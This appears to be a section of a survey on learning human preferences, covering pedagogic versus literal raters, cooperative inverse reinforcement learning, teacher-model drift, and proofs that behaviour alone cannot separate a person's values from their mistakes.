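People can also choose which kind of feedback to give, a choice that Jeon and colleagues call *meta-choice* and treat as evidence in its own right. In their example, a person watching a robot near some lava can correct its route or switch it off. A learner that accounts for the choice between these options rules out more reward functions than one that considers only the feedback itself. The advantage disappears if people choose the type of feedback at random and grows as they choose it more carefully. Likewise, a user who rewrites a chatbot's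 answer has passed up the easier option of a thumbs down, perhaps because they thought the answer was worth saving.

Raters in RLHF seldom choose which outputs to compare. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, object that this treats people as passive oracles and wastes what they know. They have the teacher construct the pairs instead. If 16 reward functions are still possible, the learner's best question splits them evenly and leaves 8, a gain of one bit, because the learner doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the answer may be able to show a pair that leaves only 4, a gain of two bits.

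In simulations, a learner needed about half as many rounds to learn the reward from such a teacher as it did by asking its own questions. The simulated teacher always knew exactly what the learner believed. The advantage shrinks when the teacher's information about the learner is out of date, and human raters in RLHF usually have no such information.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

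*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game to explain why a person would give up the better option in order to teach. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the person's reward. For example, if the person wants coffee, the robot is rewarded when the person gets coffee, not when the robot does. Only the person knows the reward function, though both know how likely each possible function was at the start. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but both benefit when they do.

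In the paper's example, the person and the robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if they are worth exactly the same. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The table compares the two choices when the robot assumes the person is ignoring it.

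| The person makes | Value to the person | The robot then makes | Value to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. Choosing one of each gives the highest total when 1 + 50 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that accounts for this will no longer take one of each as proof that the two items are worth exactly the same. It will also infer a stronger preference for staples when the person chooses two staples, with an average θ of 0.22 instead of 0.25.

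The example proves that doing the best thing may not be the best way to teach a robot that learns from demonstrations, even when the robot assumes it is watching an expert who simply does the best thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to break this assumption on purpose.

They also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In one case, the expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator visited both valuable spots. Overall, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, including the reward they lost by being wrong. The simulated demonstrators knew how the robot would learn, but few real users do.

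Finding the best pair of strategies is easier here than in most games with hidden information, because only the reward function is hidden. The person's and robot's strategies need to depend only on the current situation and the robot's beliefs. But this solution assumes that the two can agree on their strategies before the game starts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a strategy.

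The shared reward also fits some raters better than others. Someone who trains a household robot will live with what it learns, but a paid contractor who compares chatbot answers usually won't, and may earn more by working quickly. The contractor has little reason to teach unless the instructions or the pay provide one.

### A robot that expects to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfectly rational person in this game with a Boltzmann-rational one. They write the person's choice and the robot's inference as

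P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, robot's belief, θ))

new belief in θ ∝ P(action | θ) × old belief in θ

Q is how well the team can expect to do from this point on if the person wants θ and takes that action. It includes the benefit of the robot being better informed, so the person teaches when teaching helps and otherwise does the task. In the equations for the grass example, the walker's only aim is to inform the learner.

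The two lines depend on each other because the value of an action depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and what the robot concludes depends on how valuable the action would have been under each goal. Working backwards from the end of the task, Fisac and colleagues look for action values and robot conclusions that are consistent with each other, which they call a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*.

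Their test is a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, a cook wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot initially believes that the cook wants salad, which does. The cook waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that the cook acts as though the robot already knew the recipe, and fails to work out what the cook wants. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

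With four possible recipes, the team compared how often the pair made the right meal.

| How reliably the person chooses | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot is literal | Person teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large except when the person chooses almost at random. But the simulated person in the right-hand column follows the model that the robot assumes, and the comparison changes both the person and the robot at once. The figures show how much a person and a robot who understand each other could gain, but not that a real cook would behave this way.

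Even two perfect reasoners can misunderstand each other if more than one equilibrium exists. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red to ask for the red object seems natural, but pressing red to ask for the blue one works equally well if both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and a robot needs to find the same one. Conventions for feedback are less obvious. One user may skip the thumbs up to signal that an answer was fine, while another may skip it to signal that the answer wasn't worth rating.

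### What a rater leaves out

Raters can teach more by giving reasons than by only choosing an option. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to choose between two options and then say which features mattered. The researchers assume that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to the choice.

One of their tasks is choosing mushrooms that vary in six features, including colour, smell and weight. Suppose a rater prefers mushroom A to mushroom B and mentions only colour. The method swaps the other features between the two, one or more at a time, and records that the rater would still prefer the mushroom with A's colour. If all five unmentioned features differ, they can be swapped in 31 combinations, so one answer yields 31 extra comparisons.

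The full method also asks which mushroom is better on individual features, and adds those answers to the training loss:

loss = (1 − w) × loss on whole mushrooms + w × loss on single features

Each part is an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and a weight of w = 0.5 worked best. In simulations with perfectly accurate raters, the combined method learned the reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone. It helped most when only one of the six features mattered, which is when an unmentioned feature is most likely to be irrelevant. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where real people wrote descriptions of what they wanted, such as a particular airline, and GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

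Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question, and had each answer 30 questions. The combined method again learned fastest. People who judged every feature without giving a description took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but people who described the important features did not. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort. The participants had also learned the reward function beforehand and practised calculating scores from it, so they knew exactly which features mattered.

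Real raters often don't mention every feature that matters. The rater who preferred the friendly answer about the rental contract might explain the choice by mentioning the draft letter but not the notice period, having never noticed that it was wrong. The method would then swap the notice periods and record that the rater prefers the answer with the letter whichever answer is correct, turning one oversight into a lesson that accuracy doesn't matter. Peng and colleagues limit the damage somewhat by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so the method doesn't assume that an unmentioned feature could take any value without changing the choice.

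The swap treats silence about a feature as proof that the feature doesn't matter, as with the pavement at the fixed point of the grass example. A less drastic method would estimate how often raters mention something they care about. If they mention it 90% of the time, and never mention things they don't care about, silence lowers the probability that a feature matters from 50% to 0.1 divided by (0.1 + 1), or 9%. If they mention it only half the time, the probability falls to 33%, and 31 confident new comparisons are hard to justify. Swapping is also harder with text, because nobody can simply exchange the toxicity of two chatbot answers and leave everything else unchanged, the way they can with the weights of two mushrooms.

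## When the learner misjudges how the rater is reasoning

A pragmatic learner's stronger conclusions are justified only if the rater was teaching, and developers seldom know whether that was so. Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal rater as a teacher never gives a better result than treating a teacher as a literal rater, and can give a much worse one.

### Four pairings and a short proof

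In the earlier example, a user may or may not like draft letters. Users who like them click thumbs up half the time if they are literal and three-quarters of the time if they are teaching, and users who don't like them never click. When there is no thumbs up, the literal learner therefore assigns a probability of 1/3 to the user liking the letters, and the pragmatic learner assigns 1/5.

Suppose the chatbot must decide whether to include a letter in its next answer. A letter earns 3 points with a user who likes letters and loses 1 point with a user who doesn't, so including one raises the expected score if the chance that the user likes letters is above 1/4. The literal learner therefore always includes a letter, while the pragmatic learner includes one only after a click. If half of all users like letters, the average results are as follows.

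| User | Learner | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 1.125 |
| Teaching | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan show that the four pairings always come in this order, though some may tie. If U(rater, learner) is the payoff to a pair, the proof takes three steps:

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal), because the pragmatic learner is the best possible response to a teacher.

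A teacher who has adapted to a literal learner does at least as well with it as a literal rater would, so U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal rater, literal).

U(literal rater, literal) ≥ U(literal rater, pragmatic), because the literal learner is the best possible response to a literal rater.

A teacher chooses feedback with a literal learner in mind, so a literal learner still benefits from the teaching even though it misses some of the meaning. A literal rater doesn't adapt feedback to any learner, so the pragmatic learner treats the missing click as a hint that the user never meant to give. It then stops writing letters for half of the literal users who like them.

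The proof assumes that the rater and learner share a payoff, either the reward the learner later earns or the accuracy of its inference. It also assumes that the learner responds as well as possible to the kind of rater it expects. The rater can be irrational in any way, as long as trying to teach a literal learner doesn't lower the payoff. That condition can fail, as with the rater who exaggerates by giving 1 out of 5 to punish one invented citation, when an honest 3 would have taught a literal learner more.

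A developer chooses the learner but not the rater, so the ranking does not prove that a literal learner is always the right choice. In the example, a pragmatic learner scores 0.125 points higher than a literal learner with a teaching user and 0.25 lower with a literal user, so it is the better choice if more than two-thirds of users teach. This threshold depends on the task. The proof shows only that the literal learner's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic learner's.

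### Sixty people in a grid

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), the experiment with coloured tiles in which some of the 60 participants knew that a learner would watch their route. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The learner had to guess the right one from a person's route.

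The pragmatic learner needed a model of how people teach. Milli and Dragan took theirs from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), in which a teacher values each step at

points earned + κ × rise in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were only playing for points than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic learner should also have done best with the people who were teaching, but the literal learner was slightly more accurate even with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that assuming people were teaching didn't help than that it did harm.

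When simulated teachers followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better, as expected, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model. Perhaps some of them weren't teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only playing for points, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

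In another model, each person switches between teaching and acting literally from one move to the next. An even mix fitted the teaching group best, and the pragmatic learner was 97% accurate with simulated people who all used that mix. Its accuracy was again 90% when each simulated person used the mix that best fitted one real participant.

These mixtures don't fully explain the result, because at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify, and those departures hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one. Milli and Dragan consider these unidentified departures a better reason to prefer a literal learner than the mixtures they could measure.

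Expecting to be taught does not seem to hurt human observers. In a 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed new participants 464 routes from the same experiment and asked which colours were safe. They also told some of these observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the answer. Being told this raised the odds of a correct answer by about 14%, with no sign that the effect depended on whether it was true. Routes from people who really were teaching had a larger effect, raising the odds by about 50%. That fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that developers might do better to make learners easier to teach than to make them expect teaching.

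All these results come from demonstrations, which give a teacher far more ways to convey information than the two labels of a comparison. The possible benefit and harm of a pragmatic learner should therefore both be smaller with comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues argue in their survey that findings of this kind also apply to RLHF, but the grid data can't show how often RLHF raters try to teach.

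### When better predictions give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people did not make its estimates of the reward function more accurate. The model they gave it, the move-by-move mixture, predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than the original model did.

They then used an example with nine observations to prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring what people want. The example is abstract, but we can imagine nine chatbot users, some of whom want short answers and others detail.

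| What the user wants | Says "too long" | Says nothing | Asks for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (3 users) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Detail (6 users) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models correctly describe the users who want short answers. Model 1 also correctly gives the other users a 1/3 chance of saying nothing and a 2/3 chance of asking for more. Model 2 swaps these two probabilities.

The *predictive likelihood* is the probability a model assigns to all nine reactions, given what each user wants. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, for model 2, so it is four times as high for model 1.

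The *inferential likelihood* runs the other way. It is the probability a learner gives to what all nine users want, knowing their reactions. Both models identify the six users who said something with certainty, so only the three silent users make a difference. The learner starts out assuming that the two kinds of user are equally common. Under model 1, a silent user is equally likely to be either kind, so the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under model 2, a silent user wants detail with probability 2/3, which gives (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.)

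Model 2 does better because its mistake happens to cancel an error in the learner's prior, which assumes that half of users want detail when six of the nine do. With the correct prior, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 0.128. Correcting the model of behaviour without also correcting the prior therefore makes the inference worse here.

A wrong prior can't explain the grid results, because participants played one round with each of the eight reward functions and the learner weighted all eight equally. But a model can also improve its predictive likelihood by capturing habits unrelated to what people want, such as a tendency to turn left, without helping the learner infer anyone's goal.

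Developers could fit a model of the person to infer rewards accurately instead of predicting behaviour accurately. Milli and Dragan warn that this is much harder to compute, because the probability of each reward function depends on how well all the others explain the behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by not modelling the person at all. They train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known, so developers don't have to decide in advance whether the people in the examples were teaching.

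Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards become as good as the behaviour allows. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations were only reaching gestures toward the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards ended up about 82% closer to the goal than it started, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

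The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way after training as they did in the examples. It could fail if users learned how the system responds and changed their behavior to teach it. The method also needs many tasks with known rewards, and most of the robot experiments used 1,280 tasks. Researchers can create such tasks by giving participants a points system in a game, but nobody has a comparable record of what chatbot users want.

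### Inferring how far ahead someone is thinking

A learner can infer whether a person is teaching instead of assuming it either way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, point out that an observer may be unsure whether an action is meant as a message, and can reason about that and the person's beliefs at the same time. This makes little difference for a single click, which gives almost no evidence about which kind of user it came from. If half of users teach, a learner who sees no thumbs up should assign a 27% probability to the user liking letters, between the literal learner's 33% and the pragmatic learner's 20%.

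Language can reveal more about how a person is trying to help. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction (take the spotted red mushroom) or a description (spots are worth 1 point). Instructions work well for the patch the guide can see, while descriptions also help at later patches.

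The best message therefore depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of patches the tourist will visit:

value of a message = (1/H) × benefit at this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average benefit at other patches

If H is 1, only the visible patch counts. If H is 4, the other patches get three-quarters of the weight. A listener who doesn't know H can infer it together with the reward function r:

P(r | message) ∝ P(r) × Σ P(message | r, H) × P(H)

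The sum runs over the possible horizons. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the listener should be cautious about applying it elsewhere, while a description justifies a broader conclusion because it makes a long horizon more likely.

In the experiment, 99 people produced 2,772 messages advising tourists with horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Sumers and colleagues gave the messages to several simulated listeners and measured how well each listener would choose at new patches, and how much reward it would lose over 25 choices if it kept learning by trial and error.

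| Listener | Average reward at new patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly but significantly better at new patches than the one that knew it. This is possible because people didn't follow the theory exactly, even when the researchers had set the horizon. Once the listeners also learned by trial and error, the one that knew the horizon did better. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a listener unsure about the horizon is also less sure about the rewards, which slows it down.

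Participants also exaggerated less than the theory predicts. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should sometimes claim that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1, because the larger number has more influence. Participants regularly chose the true number instead.

Even the pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did better than the literal one. This seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's advice, but every participant had been asked to give the most helpful message, so the experiment included no literal speakers. It shows that a learner can handle uncertainty about how far ahead a teacher is thinking, but it didn't test whether a learner can tell a teacher from someone who isn't teaching.

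### Telling the teacher what the learner knows

A teacher can also be wrong about the learner. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studied this with a card-sorting task in which people taught a hidden rule to a virtual learner. People who teach a rule about shape may keep showing cards that fit it, forget to rule out other explanations such as colour, and then think the learner knows more than it does.

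The team's learner estimated what the teacher thought the learner knew. When the teacher seemed too optimistic, the learner gave an *understanding statement*, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and added that another class was still possible. Each of 30 people taught this learner and two others that could report only their own uncertainty. After two-part replies, people chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that gave understanding statements, and they rated its feedback as more useful. They didn't finish significantly faster or feel more confident that the learner had understood.

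Mirenzi and Admoni apply the idea to learners taught by several people in turn. They call the gap between what a learner knows and what a teacher thinks it knows *teacher-model drift*. For example, one family member shows a household robot where the cutlery goes, and another then shows it where the mug goes. When the first returns, they may waste time teaching the robot about the mug.

Suppose a robot is considering 16 possible reward functions, and a lesson from one teacher leaves only 4. A second teacher who missed the lesson still thinks all 16 are possible, so the drift is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. The second teacher might then choose a comparison that rules out 12 of the 16, but the robot learns nothing from it if the first lesson already ruled out those 12.

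To reduce the drift, the robot shows the teacher two arrangements and marks the one it believes is better. A *mean statement* summarises the robot's average belief and is the same for every teacher. A *targeted statement* is chosen from those consistent with everything the robot believes, to correct as much as possible of this teacher's picture of the robot. In the example, a statement that ruled out all 12 reward functions would remove the drift, while one that ruled out only 6 would leave 1.3 bits of drift.

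The robot can still interpret each comparison literally. This pairing of a teacher with a literal learner comes second in Milli and Dragan's ranking and avoids the risk of reading too much into what a literal rater does.

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each, with rewards that depended on 10 to 30 features. They counted the rounds the learner needed to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward. Teachers who always knew what the learner knew needed about 0.8 rounds per feature, and teachers who knew only about their own lessons needed about 1.1. Targeted statements reduced the second figure to about 0.95, closing half the gap. Mean statements helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they did no better than saying nothing. Even without statements, the teachers who knew only about their own lessons did better than a learner that chose its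 own questions, which needed about 1.6 rounds per feature.

In the human study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Each person taught with no statements, with mean statements and with targeted ones. At the end, the robot's beliefs matched the true reward significantly better after targeted statements than after mean statements or none. The effects were small, at 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations of the differences between conditions, respectively. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of people did better with targeted statements than with mean ones.

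The final match also depends on what the co-teacher taught, and the co-teacher always knew exactly what the robot knew. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore measured how much regret people removed in their own rounds. On this measure, targeted statements beat no statements, but their advantage over mean statements was only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. The study gives good evidence that telling people what the robot knows helps them teach it, but little evidence that tailoring the message to each person makes them better teachers than a simple summary does.

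Tailoring also depends on a guess about what the person thinks the robot knows. In the simulations, the robot knew this exactly, but with real people it had to assume that they drew the same conclusions from their lessons as it did and took in everything it told them.

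## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every rater model so far describes both what a person wants and how that person chooses, and the developer has to assume the second to infer the first. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that developers cannot avoid such assumptions by learning both from behaviour, however much of it they observe.

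### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose a rater compares many pairs of answers, each with one flattering answer and one accurate answer, and picks the flattering one every time. At least three explanations are consistent with these choices.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Picks the better answer |
| Accuracy | Tries to pick the better answer, but flattery sways them |
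| Accuracy | Always picks the worse answer |

Each explanation gives every recorded choice a probability of 1. If all three start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule leaves each at one third after a million labels. Ordinary RLHF does not detect this tie, because the Bradley-Terry model includes only the explanation in the top row, with some random error. The fitted model therefore represents the rater as valuing flattery, and more labels increase the statistical confidence in that result.

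Other comparisons can separate these three explanations. If both answers are unflattering, the rater swayed by flattery picks the accurate one, the contrary rater picks the inaccurate one, and the rater who wants only flattery has no reason to prefer either. But picking the accurate one also fits a rater who makes no mistakes and wants flattery first and accuracy second. The new data rules out some explanations but leaves others that differ just as much about what the rater wants.

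### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call a way of choosing a *planner*, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

Even in the easiest case, where the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, it cannot rule out any reward function. This is because, for any reward function, some planner ignores it and produces the person's behaviour anyway. For instance, a rater might want all answers in Latin but pick flattering English ones out of unbreakable habit.

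This is a *no-free-lunch* result, a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions about the problem. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding that ideal comparisons determine rewards up to a constant, because that finding assumed a known rater model.

An AI system that relies on behaviour alone can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. Suppose the system must choose between a flattering answer and an accurate one, where one is worth 1 and the other −1, but it can't tell which. If it always flatters, it may lose 2 points per answer compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average in either case, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

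### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually avoid absurd explanations, such as that a rater secretly longs for Latin, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length.

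Suppose the shortest program for the rater's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. No planner and reward function that produce this behaviour can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function is itself a way of producing it. But several useless explanations need only a few bits more than 1,000:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the most points. On this account they never make a mistake.
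- The person loses 1 point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always picks the action with the fewest points. On this account they do nothing but make mistakes.

A sensible explanation might be that the rater wants accuracy but is swayed by flattery, more so when tired and less so on familiar topics. Specifying the size of each bias in each situation takes extra bits. If this explanation is 20 bits longer than the explanation that the rater wants nothing, a simplicity prior makes it about a million times less probable. The rater's behaviour can't change that ratio, because both explanations fit it perfectly.

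The argument requires a programming language that can express simple operations, such as picking the highest number or adding a minus sign, in a short program. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that a very long search has found no simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. This evidence is suggestive, but a simple rule may still exist.

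Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite. Someone who wants accuracy and tries to get it behaves exactly like someone who wants inaccuracy and tries to avoid it. Describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs, and a system that acted on that description would do the worst thing possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

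### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are claims about what someone wants, or about what counts as choosing well, that observation alone can't establish.

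Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give several examples of assumptions about people's values. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A third is that an idealised version of someone's preferences should leave out their unconscious prejudices. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious" errors in a dataset.

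The Bradley-Terry model also contains a normative assumption, that raters pick the better answer more often than the worse one. RLHF can learn anything only because this assumption rules out the contrary rater and the rater who wants nothing. The no-free-lunch result shows that choices alone can't confirm the assumption, not that RLHF fails to learn what people want. A developer can check whether the model predicts choices well, but a rater who wants flattery and one who is swayed by it may make the same choices.

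Knowing how someone reaches a decision might help separate their values from their mistakes, but only if we can already interpret the process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to please Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her decision process would show which is true only to someone who already knew which part of it represents her chance of winning.

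### Error-free choices, known biases and regrets

Suppose a developer knows that a rater makes no mistakes when answers are one sentence long. If the rater picks a short accurate answer over a short flattering one, accuracy matters more to them than flattery in short answers. To conclude that picking a long flattering answer is a mistake, the developer has to assume that the same values apply to long answers, where the rater may want something different. The developer also can't learn from the choices alone that some of them are error-free, because the contrary planner fits those choices as well as it fits any others.

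Knowing the rater's biases can be just as useful for inferring their values. Suppose flattery makes an answer seem 2 points better than it is, β is 1, and the rater picks the flattering answer 73% of the time. That rate means the flattering answer seems 1 point better to the rater than the other answer, so without the 2-point bias it must be 1 point worse. Gorman and Armstrong assume that known biases and known behaviour together reveal all preferences except those that would never affect any action. That exception can be large. If flattery is so powerful that the rater always picks the flattering answer, we can't tell how much they value accuracy, even if we know about the bias.

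Researchers also have to find out that the bias is worth 2 points. They could pay raters for picking accurate answers and see how often the raters still choose flattering ones, but this would assume that the payment determined what the raters wanted.

If a rater says, "I wish I had picked the accurate one," that statement is also behaviour, though most people would count it as strong evidence of a mistake. It could come from someone who wants accuracy or from someone who enjoys flattery and is embarrassed to admit it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) makes a similar point about asking people to write down their own reward functions, because the biases that affect what people do may also affect what they report.

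Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Trusting people's regrets over their first choices is therefore also a normative assumption, though a plausible one, at least when the person has since learned something relevant, such as that the flattering answer was false.

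### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

If a learner knows exactly how someone errs, the errors can be more informative than perfect choices. Chan and colleagues show this in a simulated driving task. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars, however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned and considered four possible reward functions. It typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, but only 25%, no better than guessing, after watching the far-sighted driver.

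Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism and short-sightedness, in small random environments. At the right strength, seven of the eight revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. Behaviour reveals more about the reward when it changes more with the reward, and a perfect planner may do the same thing under many different rewards. Boltzmann-rational raters are informative for the same reason, since their occasional errors show how large a reward gap is.

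This advantage depends on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

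However, a learner with an approximate model of the person's bias often did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption, even when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength or the wrong form of short-sightedness. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real raters have several at once.

### How much a nearly right model costs

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited observations of someone's actions. If the aim is only to find the best behaviour, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice succeeds with anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If the learned reward must also rank all other behaviours correctly, this learner tolerates only a wrong value of β, the parameter for how consistently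 the person chooses better actions. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors.

In the flattery example, the rater wants accuracy but picks the flattering answer 73% of the time. Because this is more than half, the learner ranks the two answers in the wrong order. If the rater had picked the flattering answer only 40% of the time, the learner would have ranked them correctly but underestimated how strongly the rater prefers the accurate one.

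A learner can also go wrong by misjudging how someone plans. Skalse and Abate show that it can't guarantee finding the best behaviour if it is wrong about the person's *discount rate* (γ, which sets how much later rewards count) or about what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error, although they had earlier expected small errors of this kind to lead to similar rewards.

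Suppose a person whose true discount rate is 0.99 doesn't care whether a robot crouches for one step and then stands up. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.98 could explain this indifference by giving 1,000 points for crouching and taking away 1,020.4 for standing up, because at 0.98 the later loss counts as 1,000 and the two cancel. At the true rate, the later loss counts as about 1,010, so the robot loses about 10 points overall by crouching, which may outweigh everything else in the task. If the two discount rates are closer together, larger rewards have the same effect.

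Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They begin with bad news of their own. For any dataset from a task with continuous actions, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. That person is highly contrived, because their behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Under further conditions, Hong and colleagues prove that

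average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the rater model

where c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. Halving the error in the rater model therefore halves the limit on the reward error. It need not halve the error itself, and Milli and Dragan's example showed that a model that predicts behaviour better can still make worse inferences.

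The main condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails, even though it sounds natural.

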